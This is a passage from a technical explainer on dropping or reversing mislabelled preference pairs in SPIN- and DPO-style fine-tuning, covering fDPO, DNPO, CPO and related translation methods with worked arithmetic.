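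5. If the new answer scores higher, remove the pair for good.
6. Train the model with DPO on the remaining pairs for one epoch, then go back to step 3.

fDPO uses the new answer only for the comparison and never includes it in the loss. Morimura and colleagues argue that this makes fDPO less dependent on an accurate reward model than online methods, which train on newly generated answers. A wrong score can make fDPO drop a good pair, but it can't make it train on a bad new answer.

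fDPO never scores the rejected answer. Suppose the chosen answer scores 4, the rejected one 2 and the new one 5. fDPO drops the pair even though its label is correct, because the model can already write something better than the answer it would be learning from.

### Applying it to demonstrations and model samples

In a SPIN pair, the rejected answer is already a sample from the current model, so the developer can skip step 3, at least at the start of an iteration, and score that sample against the demonstration. If the sample wins, the pair's label is wrong, because it marks the demonstration as the better answer.

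This matters when the model only occasionally beats a demonstration. Suppose it does so one time in five. Because fDPO generates a new answer, it has a 20% chance of dropping the pair in the first epoch, even if the stored rejected answer is poor and the label is correct. If the developer scores the stored answer instead, the pair is dropped only when that answer beats the demonstration, which means the pair really was mislabelled. The demonstration may still have been worth learning from, but not when paired with a better answer.

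Step 2 doesn't work with SPIN's pairs. The demonstration is always the preferred answer in them, so a reward model trained on them would learn to recognise demonstrations rather than good answers, and it would rarely score the model's answer higher. The developer needs a reward model trained on pairs that someone has compared.

Dropping pairs also lets training continue after the model matches its data, when plain SPIN would stop. The demonstration and the model's answer are then two draws from the same distribution, and with a perfect judge, the filter keeps only the pairs in which the demonstration is better. On average, the chosen answers are at the 67th percentile of the model's own output for quality and the rejected ones at the 33rd, so training still pushes quality up.

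### Does a poor chosen answer do more harm than a good rejected one?

Training on a false label makes a poor answer more likely and a good one less likely. Morimura and colleagues think the second effect matters less, because a model can usually answer a prompt well in many other ways. Making a poor answer more likely is worse, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so the good answers together become less likely.

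This treats each answer as a separate item, but a training step that lowers the probability of one good answer usually lowers the probability of similar answers too. If the rejected samples are all good in the same way, for example because they do the task while the demonstrations decline, training could suppress that behavior in general.

Morimura and colleagues support the argument with a result they call Proposition B.1. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The proposition assumes that the two gradients have about the same length, that they are nearly orthogonal, and that the learning rate $\alpha$ is small. One DPO step on the pair changes the model's parameters by

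$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\beta w\,(g_c-g_r)$$

where $w$ is the pair's weight. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by about $\Delta\theta\cdot g_c$. Because $g_c\cdot g_r$ is close to zero, this is roughly $\alpha\beta w\lVert g_c\rVert^2$. The rejected answer's log-probability falls by about the same amount. A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so

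$$\frac{|\Delta\pi(y_c)|}{|\Delta\pi(y_r)|}\approx\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)}=\delta$$

If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, then $\delta=5$. Raising the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.01 adds about 0.001 to its probability, while lowering the rejected answer's by the same amount subtracts about 0.0002. Morimura and colleagues say that $\delta$ generally rises above 1 as DPO training proceeds, so the quality of the chosen answer matters more.

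They also say that the assumptions are strong and may fail for some datasets. To check them, they had GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) write 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" and compared the gradients in all 120 pairs. The gradients had similar lengths and were close to orthogonal. But continuations of such an open prompt are likely to be unrelated, while two answers to a factual question may share most of their words. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), when the two answers are similar, a DPO step can lower the chosen answer's probability, and by more than the rejected one's.

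Other analyses seem to contradict the proposition. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) finds that when the rejected answer is already unlikely, DPO's gradient tends to lower that answer's probability quickly and barely change the chosen answer's. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the size of the ratio between the loss's slopes, chosen to rejected, as $1/\delta$. If the chosen answer has probability 0.10 and the rejected answer 0.02, the loss is five times steeper for the rejected answer. These slopes treat the probabilities as if training could adjust them directly, but training adjusts the model's parameters. *AdaDPO* (2026) points out that DPO's gradients are balanced for log-probabilities, so under the proposition's assumptions, the steeper slope doesn't make the rejected answer's probability move further.

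A bigger problem for SPIN pairs is that $\delta$ is often below 1, because the sample can stay more likely than the demonstration during training. In the earlier example with log-probabilities of −38 and −34, $\delta$ is about 0.018, so the sample's probability is about 55 times as sensitive as the demonstration's. The proposition then suggests that the good rejected answer is the concern. Dropping a model win still makes sense because it removes both the poor chosen answer and the better rejected one.

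Experiments provide better evidence that chosen answers matter. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They had five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and varied which two went into the pair. The scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers that corrects for length.

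| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from worst to high subtracted only 2.9. However, the reward model always ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the rejected answer is better, as it is in every pair the model wins.

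Pan and colleagues also studied a setup close to SPIN, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones. They proved that, for small $\beta$, this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In their experiments on UltraFeedback, the two methods had similar AlpacaEval 2 scores, with 37.6 for this form of DPO and 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning. If the methods are nearly equivalent, dropping a pair the model wins does much the same as deleting a weak demonstration from a fine-tuning set.

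The SPIN results don't fully fit this, since another pass of supervised fine-tuning made that model worse while SPIN made it better. One likely reason is that the SPIN model had already trained on the same demonstrations, whereas Pan and colleagues chose prompts their model hadn't seen during fine-tuning.

### The AlpacaFarm experiments

Morimura and colleagues took 20,000 training prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing alignment methods. They generated the answers themselves, using small open language models called Pythia with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In place of human preferences, they used a larger public reward model, which they call the gold reward model.

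For the low-quality dataset, the language model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the gold model picked the better one as the chosen answer. For the high-quality dataset, the language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The best became the chosen answer, and a random one of the other 15 became the rejected answer. The mixed dataset took half its prompts from each.

In the first epoch, the new answer comes from the same model that wrote the chosen one, so we can estimate the filter's effect. With a perfect judge, the new answer beats the better of two answers one time in three, but the best of 16 only one time in 17. The first round of filtering would therefore remove a third of the low-quality pairs and 6% of the high-quality ones, raising the high-quality share from 50% to about 59%. A real reward model would separate the two kinds of pair less cleanly.

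Over five runs with the 1.4B model, fDPO on the mixed data performed about as well as plain DPO on the high-quality data. fDPO used a 160M-parameter reward model trained only on the mixed data. Results with the 160M language model were consistent. On the low-quality dataset alone, fDPO improved on DPO by 4.10%, with a standard error of 1.87%, so even data from a single source contained chosen answers worth removing.

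The size of the reward model had an unexpected effect. With the 160M language model, Morimura and colleagues tried reward models of 14, 70 and 160 million parameters, and the smaller ones gave better results. Earlier work had mostly found the opposite, and they leave the difference unexplained. One possibility is that the reward model scores the same pairs it trained on. A larger one can memorise which answers had the chosen label and overrate them, which would hide some of the model's wins. Morimura and colleagues do report that some overrated chosen answers survive every epoch and make up a growing share of the data. A developer whose reward model comes from other data shouldn't count on a smaller one being better. (Neither less random sampling nor a score margin improved fDPO.)

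### The Anthropic HH experiments

Anthropic HH contains conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with about 43,000 training examples for each. Morimura and colleagues used it to simulate a project with only a few high-quality answers. They kept the original answers for 25% of the data, generated the other 75% with a 2.8B Pythia model, and used the gold reward model to label the pairs. In another experiment, they used equal shares of original and generated answers. The win rates in the table show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, averaged over three runs.

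| Dataset | Original answers | DPO win rate | fDPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Helpful | 50% | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmless | 25% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Harmless | 50% | 85.6% | 95.5% |

The gold reward model's scores also improved in the 25% experiment, from 1.42 to 1.94 for helpfulness and from 2.66 to 3.20 for harmlessness. These gains are weaker evidence because the same model also labelled the training data. fDPO took slightly less time than DPO, about 2.5 days per run compared with 2.8, because the shrinking dataset saved more time than the extra epochs and scoring added.

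If the filter helps by removing poor chosen answers, its advantage should shrink when the data gets better. The advantage does shrink for helpfulness, from 8.5 points to 2.7, but it grows for harmlessness, from 5.3 points to 9.9, so data quality can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation comes from one of the printed harmlessness examples, where GPT-4o judged the fDPO answer more harmless because it avoided the conversation. Morimura and colleagues observe that this answer also seems less helpful.

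Two human annotators independently compared the fDPO and DPO answers to 50 helpfulness prompts and 50 harmlessness prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred fDPO in 66% of the helpfulness judgements and 60% of the harmlessness ones. With 100 judgements per dataset, the margin of error would be about 10 points if the judgements were independent, but it is probably wider because both annotators saw the same answers. The helpfulness result is fairly convincing, but the harmlessness result could be chance.

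All of these language models are very small by current standards, and none of the experiments compares a model with human-written demonstrations. The models generated every AlpacaFarm answer and most of the Anthropic HH answers, so the judge rarely had to choose between human and machine writing, the comparison in which the biases described earlier matter most.

### Later methods that drop pairs

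Researchers have since applied filters directly to SPIN-style pairs in tasks where a program can check the answer. *SPFT-SQL* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does this for translating questions into database queries. It runs the model's query and the reference query, then sets a factor $R$ to 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. This factor multiplies both log ratios in the SPIN loss, so when $R=0$, the loss for that pair is constant and its gradient is zero.

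Plain SPIN did worse on this task than no tuning at all. A 1.5B Qwen coding model answered 72.4% of the questions correctly on the Spider development set and 40.6% on the harder BIRD set before tuning, but only 67.6% and 21.0% after SPIN. Supervised fine-tuning reached 76.8% and 44.3%, and Zhang and colleagues' full method reached 79.7% and 54.0%. But the full method also trains on newly generated questions and queries and takes its rejected answers from the weakest model of an earlier stage, so these scores don't show how much the filter contributed.

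*FormulaSPIN* comes closer to isolating the effect. It skips formulas that fail to run or exactly match the reference, and in one experiment it also gave zero weight to formulas written differently from the reference but producing the same result. In the table, "correct result" means the formula gives the same output as the reference, and "exact match" means the text is identical too.

| Training | Correct result | Exact match |
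|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 81.1% | 68.2% |
| Plain SPIN | 82.4% | 70.6% |
| Equivalent formulas dropped | 86.9% | 70.1% |
| Equivalent formulas given a small, growing weight | 87.1% | 74.9% |

Dropping the equivalent formulas gives almost all of the improvement in correct results. The small weight mainly makes the formulas look more like the references, which is useful only if the references are well written. In a manual check of 500 examples, about 18% could be more concise or idiomatic.

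Both filters remove ties rather than model wins. If the reference query or formula is wrong and the model's is right, their results differ, so the filter keeps the pair at full weight and training pushes the model away from the right answer. Finding these cases requires a judge that doesn't assume the reference is correct.

Some methods avoid a separate judge. Morimura and colleagues suggested using DPO's implicit reward in place of a reward model, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs this way. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) includes a filter that drops the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins. It also proposes a filter that compares each pair's gradient with the average gradient of the pairs around it.

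These signals work less well for SPIN pairs. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of a SPIN iteration, so the margins can't rank the pairs until after some training. The average gradient is a useful guide only if most labels are right, but half the labels are wrong by the time the model matches its demonstrations.

### The prompts that disappear

Dropping a pair also drops its prompt. If the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, filters 1,000 pairs of which the model truly wins 300, it drops 270 pairs with false labels and 280 with correct ones. Only 30 of the remaining 450 pairs have false labels, so their share falls from 30% to under 7%, but the developer loses 40% of the correctly labelled pairs.

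A judge with $t=s=0.7$ would drop 420 pairs and leave 90 false labels among the remaining 580, or about 16%. The judge that leans towards the model therefore leaves a smaller share of false labels, so its bias is easy to overlook when checking only the surviving pairs.

The filter also drops more pairs for some kinds of prompts than for others. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts ask for stories and half ask for facts, and the judge prefers the model's answer for 90% of the stories and 20% of the factual questions. The filter leaves 50 story pairs and 400 factual ones, so stories fall from half of the data to 11%. If people would prefer the model's answer in only half of the story pairs, at least 200 of the 450 dropped story pairs had correct labels, and their demonstrations could have taught the model to write less like a machine.

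Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. Their theorem implies that the model's behaviour on dropped prompts wouldn't change. But in a real network all prompts share parameters, so training on the factual pairs can still change how the model writes stories. The DPO loss won't prevent this, because it compares the model with its reference model only on answers in the training pairs. Where the model is better than its demonstrations, dropping those prompts does less harm, but its skill on them can still change.

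A developer can catch much of this by recording the share of dropped pairs for each type of prompt and having people check the types with the highest shares. It's also possible to keep doubtful pairs and reduce their influence. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how uncertain the score of each answer is. In the simplest of their schemes, the pair's weight becomes

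$$\sigma\big(-(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-(u_w-u_l)\big)$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and $u_w$ and $u_l$ are their uncertainties. If the implicit rewards are equal and the chosen answer's uncertainty is one point higher, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Equal uncertainties cancel out, however, so a pair with two very doubtful scores keeps its full weight. Their main method avoids this by scaling each implicit reward separately.

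It performed better overall than plain DPO on Anthropic HH, but with GPT-2 Medium, another very small model. The uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble of models, so they are high only where the models disagree. If all the models prefer machine-written stories, the story pairs will look certain.

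## Reversing the pairs the model wins

Reversing a pair keeps both answers and swaps their labels, whereas dropping it discards the better answer along with the worse one. Yang and colleagues reverse pairs for chat models in the part of DNPO they call dynamic sample labelling. Xu and colleagues do something similar for translation, with three candidate answers instead of two.

### Dynamic sample labelling

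The first DNPO iteration is a plain SPIN round. Each later iteration labels its pairs like this:

1. The current model answers every prompt.
2. GPT-4o-mini scores the demonstration and the model sample separately, from 0 to 100.
3. The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. If the scores are equal, the demonstration does.

With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

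$$\sum_i \ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}|x_i)}{\pi_k(y_{w,i}|x_i)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}|x_i)}{\pi_k(y_{l,i}|x_i)}\right)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current model, frozen as the reference, and $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. This is SPIN's loss with a different rule for the labels. (Yang and colleagues also print a longer version that writes out both cases, but its ratios are upside down. Anyone who coded it literally would train the model towards the lower-scoring answers.)

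The scores are used only to decide the label, so a model sample that gets 86 against the demonstration's 85 reverses the pair just as one that gets 95 against 20 does. GPT-4o-mini is also prompted not to limit its scores to multiples of five, which makes ties rarer. With only multiples of five, both answers in the first example might have scored 85, and the demonstration would have remained the chosen answer.

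### Training towards the model's own text

In the earlier made-up pair, the demonstration has a log-probability of −40 at the start of training and the model sample has −30. If the judge prefers the sample and the developer drops the pair, it has no effect on either answer. If the developer reverses the pair instead, training on it raises the sample's log-probability and lowers the demonstration's by about the same amount, under the assumptions that Morimura and colleagues made for their proposition. But the sample is about 22,000 times as probable as the demonstration, so almost all of the change in probability goes to the sample, which the model was already more likely to write.

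The model would almost never have written that exact demonstration, so training against it mainly affects similar answers. If the rejected demonstrations share a trait, training suppresses that trait. Reversing the clothing-review pair teaches the model not to admit that it can't buy a blouse, whereas dropping the pair would only stop teaching it to admit this.

If the judge is perfect and the model matches its data, this difference disappears. The pairs the model wins then look like the pairs it loses, with the roles exchanged. Reversing them doubles the number of useful pairs, and all of the pairs push the model in the same direction as before.

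Dropping and reversing have different effects when the model's answers differ in kind from the demonstrations and the judge favors one kind. In the earlier example with 500 story prompts, the judge preferred the model's story 90% of the time, so dropping left only 50 story pairs. Reversing keeps all 500, and the model's story is the chosen answer in 450 of them. If people would prefer the model's story only half the time, at least 200 of those 450 labels are wrong. The judge's bias then trains the model toward machine-like stories, instead of only making stories rare in the training data as it would with dropping.

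DNPO's results show a faint sign of the pull towards the model's own text. Yang and colleagues measured how closely each model's new answers resembled the chosen answers it had trained on. Over three iterations, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap in words and phrases, was 0.114 for DNPO and 0.101 for SPIN. They present this as evidence of quality, but one would expect DNPO to score higher even if its answers were no better, because some of its chosen answers are the model's own writing, while all of SPIN's are ChatGPT's.

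### How much relabelling added on its own

DNPO has a second half, trainable noise, which has nothing to do with which answer is better. Yang and colleagues noticed that after the first SPIN iteration, the model's answers barely changed from one iteration to the next. They blame the wide margin between chosen and rejected answers, because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows. (The margin in the loss is zero at the start of every iteration, when the model and its reference are identical, so it can only weaken the updates later on.)

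Their remedy adds random noise to the reference model's raw output scores for the rejected answer. A small extra layer learns the size of the noise. This layer is trained to shrink the margin, while the language model is trained to widen it. A smaller margin gives the pair more weight. The method doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so it can strengthen the effect of a false label as easily as that of a true one.

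Yang and colleagues tested each of the two halves alone on Zephyr-7B, using 20,000 prompts from UltraChat. They also tried noise whose size stays fixed during training. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training in the iteration | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SPIN | 0.590 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Relabelling only | 0.597 | 0.596 | 0.588 |
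| Fixed noise only | 0.596 | 0.594 | 0.587 |
| Trainable noise only | 0.602 | 0.598 | 0.592 |
| Relabelling and trainable noise | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.595 |

Relabelling beat plain SPIN in every iteration. Across the 18 benchmark scores, it did better 15 times, worse twice and equally well once, which is more consistent than chance alone would predict. However, the benchmarks in each iteration test the same trained model, so one lucky training run could raise several scores at once. Yang and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars.

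The largest gain, 0.010 in iteration 2, depends mostly on one benchmark. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 0.276 with plain SPIN to 0.325 with relabelling, which accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. The other five benchmarks rose by only 0.002 on average. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so a score near 0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.013 from the choice of questions, which is probably too small to explain a gap of 0.049. But plain SPIN's GSM8K score moved from 0.289 to 0.316 to 0.276 over its first three iterations, so retraining with the same method can shift it by several points. The model had scored 0.318 before any SPIN training, so relabelling seems to have done more to prevent a drop in iteration 2 than to improve the model's mathematics.

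Yang and colleagues explain the gain differently. They argue that relabelling helps most in iteration 2 because the model's win rate peaks there, so plain SPIN has the most false labels. That is possible, but the win rate stayed near 30% throughout, and a small change in it seems unlikely to explain a large jump in mathematics from training on chat data.

A harder problem for the method is that fixed noise, which corrects no labels, has averages within 0.002 of relabelling's in every iteration. It also recovered most of the same loss on GSM8K in iteration 2, where it scored 0.315. Relabelling may work by removing false labels while fixed noise works equally well in some other way, or almost any disturbance may help a SPIN run that has begun to stagnate. Reversing as many pairs as the judge does, but choosing them at random, would help to distinguish these explanations. The published experiments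 don't include that test.

Relabelling alone hardly improved on stopping after the first round. The plain SPIN model averaged 0.596 after that round, and the relabelled models scored 0.597, 0.596 and 0.588 in the rounds that followed. Trainable noise did a little better, and adding relabelling to it raised the average by another 0.002 to 0.006.

These figures seem to describe a single round of relabelling applied to a model previously trained with plain SPIN. In the main experiment, where each DNPO round built on the previous DNPO model, the average reached 0.612 by iteration 3, compared with 0.595 in the table. Relabelling might therefore help more when repeated, but it might also accumulate the judge's mistakes. Neither possibility can be ruled out without a run that repeats relabelling and omits the noise.

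### Three translations of each sentence

For each prompt, a sentence to translate, Xu and colleagues compare three translations: the human reference (the demonstration), one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B, the model in training. They score all three with two reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, and rank them by the average of the two scores. The highest-ranked translation becomes the chosen answer, the lowest-ranked becomes the rejected one, and the middle one is not used.

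The human reference can be chosen, rejected or dropped. Suppose it scores 85, GPT-4's translation 92 and ALMA's 88. GPT-4's translation is then chosen and the reference rejected, so the pair is reversed, with another model's answer as the winner. If the reference had scored 90, it would have been dropped, leaving a pair of two machine translations. It would have stayed the chosen answer only if it had scored highest.

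The table shows how much each source contributed to the preference data, with both translation directions combined.

| Language paired with English | ALMA-13B | GPT-4 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Czech | 32% | 41% | 27% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Chinese | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Russian | 31% | 44% | 25% |

Xu and colleagues don't state whether these are shares of the chosen answers only, but they probably are. If the table counted rejected answers too, the reference would have to rank second of three in 46% to 66% of cases. But KIWI-XXL alone ranks the reference last, below both machine translations, for at least half of the sentences translated into English. If the shares cover only chosen answers, the human translators supplied the chosen answer for about a quarter of the sentences or fewer.

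GPT-4 supplied 35% to 44%. It was a much stronger general model than ALMA-13B, so the method is partly distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, and a developer who has only the model's own samples can't expect the same gain. Xu and colleagues retrained the model, leaving out one system's translations at a time. Losing GPT-4's mainly hurt translation into English, while losing ALMA's mainly hurt translation out of English. The model's own text was therefore useful in at least one direction, but a good deal of the gain into English came from GPT-4's translations.

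### The same pairs under different losses

Xu and colleagues trained on about 20,000 of these pairs, plus 1,000 with human labels that they say made little difference. Their method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), changes the loss as well as the labels. If $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers, and $\ell$ is the same function as in DNPO's loss, the loss for one pair is

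$$\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{P_w}{P_l}\right)-\log P_w$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model. Leaving out that model saves memory and time. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer. It guards against the failure described earlier, in which DPO widens the gap between the two answers but makes both less probable.

They then compared CPO with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. The test sentences come from WMT, an annual translation competition.

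| Translations | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Fine-tuned on chosen answers | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| Human references | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |

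According to Xu and colleagues, a gain of 1.24 points on either metric agrees with human judgement about 80% of the time. CPO gains more than this on both metrics when translating out of English, and on XCOMET when translating into English. Training with DPO on the same pairs made the model slightly worse on every measure, so the difference in this experiment came from the loss. Adding the fine-tuning term to DPO also produced significant improvements, which suggests that DPO did poorly largely because it lacked that term.

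Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) also found a milder version of this in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*. They trained TowerInstruct, a 7B translation model, on pairs selected by a metric. For translation out of English, plain DPO raised the model's score on COMET, a neural metric, from 84.32 to 84.64. However, chrF, which measures overlap with the reference in short strings of characters, fell from 52.25 to 49.90. With the fine-tuning term, COMET was 84.99 and chrF recovered to 52.42. A developer who reverses SPIN pairs and sees no benefit should therefore try this term before blaming the judge.

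The rejected translation matters too. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced it with a damaged copy of the chosen one, made by deleting some words and swapping others. For translation out of English, the KIWI-XXL score was 83.13, compared with 85.74 for the original pairs, so most of the gain disappeared. Learning to avoid garbled text does little for a model that rarely produces it. The rejected answer in a reversed pair is usually a competent human translation with some flaw, which is a more useful contrast if the flaw is real.

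CPO also shows the effect of training a model away from the demonstrations. In translation from English, the model's average BLEU score against the human references fell from 31.87 to 27.03, while the reference-free metrics rose. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason to stop using BLEU for strong translation models. They have a point, since a model that has learned to prefer other wordings will match the references less often, whether or not its translations are worse. COMET-22, a neural metric that also uses the references but depends less on exact wording, rose from 87.00 to 87.74, which suggests that the model moved away from the translators' wording more than from their meaning.

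### Whether the metrics pick better translations

KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were used both to label the CPO pairs and to score the trained model. To see how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues repeated the training with labels from each metric alone. For translation out of English, the model trained on KIWI-XXL's labels scored 85.87 on KIWI-XXL and 93.97 on XCOMET, and the model trained on XCOMET's labels scored 85.43 and 94.09. Each model scored higher on the metric that labelled its pairs, but only by 0.44 points on KIWI-XXL and 0.12 on XCOMET, which is small next to gains of about 3.1 and 1.3.

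This result is a little surprising, because the two metrics often disagree on individual sentences. In at least 13% of cases for translation into English, they differed on whether ALMA beat the reference, yet the models trained on their labels performed nearly the same in that direction too. Picking the best and worst of three translations may help, since a small scoring error is less likely to change the order when the gap is wide. But the two metrics belong to the same family, so the experiment can't reveal a mistake they share. The model also improved on BLEURT, a metric from outside the family, and the bilingual raters described earlier gave it 5.16 out of 6 for Chinese to English, up from 4.86 before CPO.

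Agrawal and colleagues checked how often the translation a metric scored highest was also among a linguist's top-rated ones. For each of two language pairs, one professional linguist rated translations of 200 sentences by five systems. The average of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, which also labelled the CPO data, succeeded for 45.5% of sentences from English to German and 46.6% from Chinese to English. Picking a system at random would succeed about 26% and 39% of the time, rather than 20%, because some sentences have more than one top-rated translation. For Chinese to English, the metrics were only a little better than chance. They would probably do better with only three candidates, as in CPO. Even so, many of the translations that CPO treats as best are probably not the ones a linguist would pick.

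One of the five systems was the CPO-trained model. For English to German, the linguist gave it 85.0 out of 100 and GPT-4 88.0, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. For Chinese to English, it scored 66.0 and GPT-4 79.1, a significant difference. On an older Chinese-to-English test set, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET had placed the two systems within half a point of each other. But the linguist rated different sentences, was the only rater, and marked up to a quarter of the Chinese sentences as problematic. CPO may well have improved ALMA, as the earlier raters found, without bringing it as close to GPT-4 as the metrics indicated.

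Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, found that such metrics can overrate fluent translations with a part missing or wrong. In one example, their base model translated an English sentence about the evacuation of nearly 100 residents into Chinese but left the word "evacuated" untranslated at the end. KIWI-XXL gave this translation 80.1 and a complete one by GPT-4o-mini only 73.9. A procedure that relied on KIWI-XXL would label the broken translation as chosen.

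Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini check how much of the source's meaning each translation keeps, then multiply the KIWI-XXL score by 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial one and 0.1 for none. The broken translation drops to 24.0 and the complete one stays at 73.9, which puts them in the right order. The check doesn't always change the order. In another example, a German notice asks people to recycle only containers that are completely empty. The base model leaves out both "only" and "completely" and gets 69.4, while GPT-4o-mini keeps "only" and gets 45.5. The base model's translation counts as a mild partial match, so its score drops to 48.6 and it still wins.

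### Leaving out the human reference

In the three translation projects that followed CPO, the pairs contain no human reference. Agrawal and colleagues pair the best and worst translations from up to six systems. One older system, NLLB-54B, supplies about 46% of the rejected translations, so the model partly learns to sound less like NLLB. Wang and colleagues use four translations by GPT-4o-mini and four by GemmaX2-28-9B, the model being trained. They pair the best of the eight with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. In *CRPO*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 translations of each sentence from the model being trained.

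The human references were still good training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their base model once on human references and once on the highest-ranked machine translations. They measured faithfulness with a coverage score, which is Gemini-2.0-Flash's estimate of how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves. The model trained on references scored 97.06 for coverage, and the one trained on machine translations scored 96.81. Their XCOMET scores were almost equal, at 87.72 and 87.79. A judge that mainly rewards fluency could therefore reject a demonstration whose strength is completeness.

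M2PO and CRPO both help show how much the results depend on a stronger model's answers. In M2PO's main experiment, the full method raised GemmaX2's XCOMET score from 87.16 to 89.67. With translations from GemmaX2 alone, the score reached 89.16, so about four-fifths of the gain remained. That version used an open 27B model instead of GPT-4o-mini to check the meaning, so a larger model still influenced the labels but supplied none of the translations.

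Cui and colleagues trained ALMA-7B using DPO plus a fine-tuning term, and compared pairs that CRPO selected from the model's own samples with the three-way pairs that Xu and colleagues had built. The three-way pairs raised the model's XCOMET score from 0.9203 to 0.9274, and CRPO's pairs raised it to 0.9311. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to distribution shift. They argue that ALMA learns less from text by GPT-4 or a human translator because it is unlike what ALMA would write. Their own results make this explanation uncertain, because when they instead paired the best and worst of the 64 samples, the XCOMET score was 0.9251. That is lower than with the three-way pairs, although three other metrics put it slightly higher. CRPO's advantage seems to come largely from how it selects pairs.

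CRPO takes the best-scoring translation as the chosen answer. To find the most instructive rejected answer to go with it, one version of the method scores each possible pair by

$$K\,(r_w-r_l)+\log\pi(y_l|x)-\log\pi(y_w|x)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the judge's scores, from 0 to 1, and $K$ is a constant, set to 50 in the experiments. The first part favours a large difference in quality. The rest favours pairs in which the model finds the worse answer more probable than the better one. CRPO discards pairs in which the rejected answer is clearly the less probable of the two, on the grounds that the model already handles them well. Compared with taking the best and worst samples, this selection improved all four metrics that Cui and colleagues report, though only by 0.0024 to 0.0075.

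The same reasoning counts against reversal. In the pair with log-probabilities of −40 for the demonstration and −30 for the model sample, keeping the label gives a probability term of +10, because the rejected answer is more probable under the model. Reversing the label changes the term to −10, and CRPO would discard the pair because the chosen answer is already far more probable. This will be true of most reversed SPIN pairs, since the model generated the chosen answer and not the rejected one. Training on a reversed pair can still help the model avoid a real fault in the demonstration, but by CRPO's measure it is less useful than training on a correctly labelled pair in which the demonstration is better.

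## Choosing between keeping, dropping and reversing, and setting the margin

The share of false labels left after each treatment depends on the true share of model wins, $p$, and on the judge's sensitivity $t$ and specificity $s$. The formulas and worked cases below are plain arithmetic on invented numbers, not results from a published study. The judge sorts the pairs into four groups:

| | Judge prefers the model sample | Judge prefers the demonstration |
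|---|---|---|
| Model sample is better | $pt$ | $p(1-t)$ |
| Demonstration is better | $(1-p)(1-s)$ | $(1-p)s$ |

Keeping every label makes all the true model wins false, so the false share is $p$. Dropping removes the left column. The false labels that remain are the model wins the judge missed, and their share of the surviving pairs is

$$\frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t)+(1-p)s}$$

Reversing leaves all the pairs in place. It corrects the model wins that the judge found, but it also spoils the correct labels in the lower left cell, so the false share is

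$$p(1-t)+(1-p)(1-s)$$

| True model wins | Judge | Keep | Drop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $t=s=0.8$ | 30% | 9.7% (62% of pairs left) | 20% |
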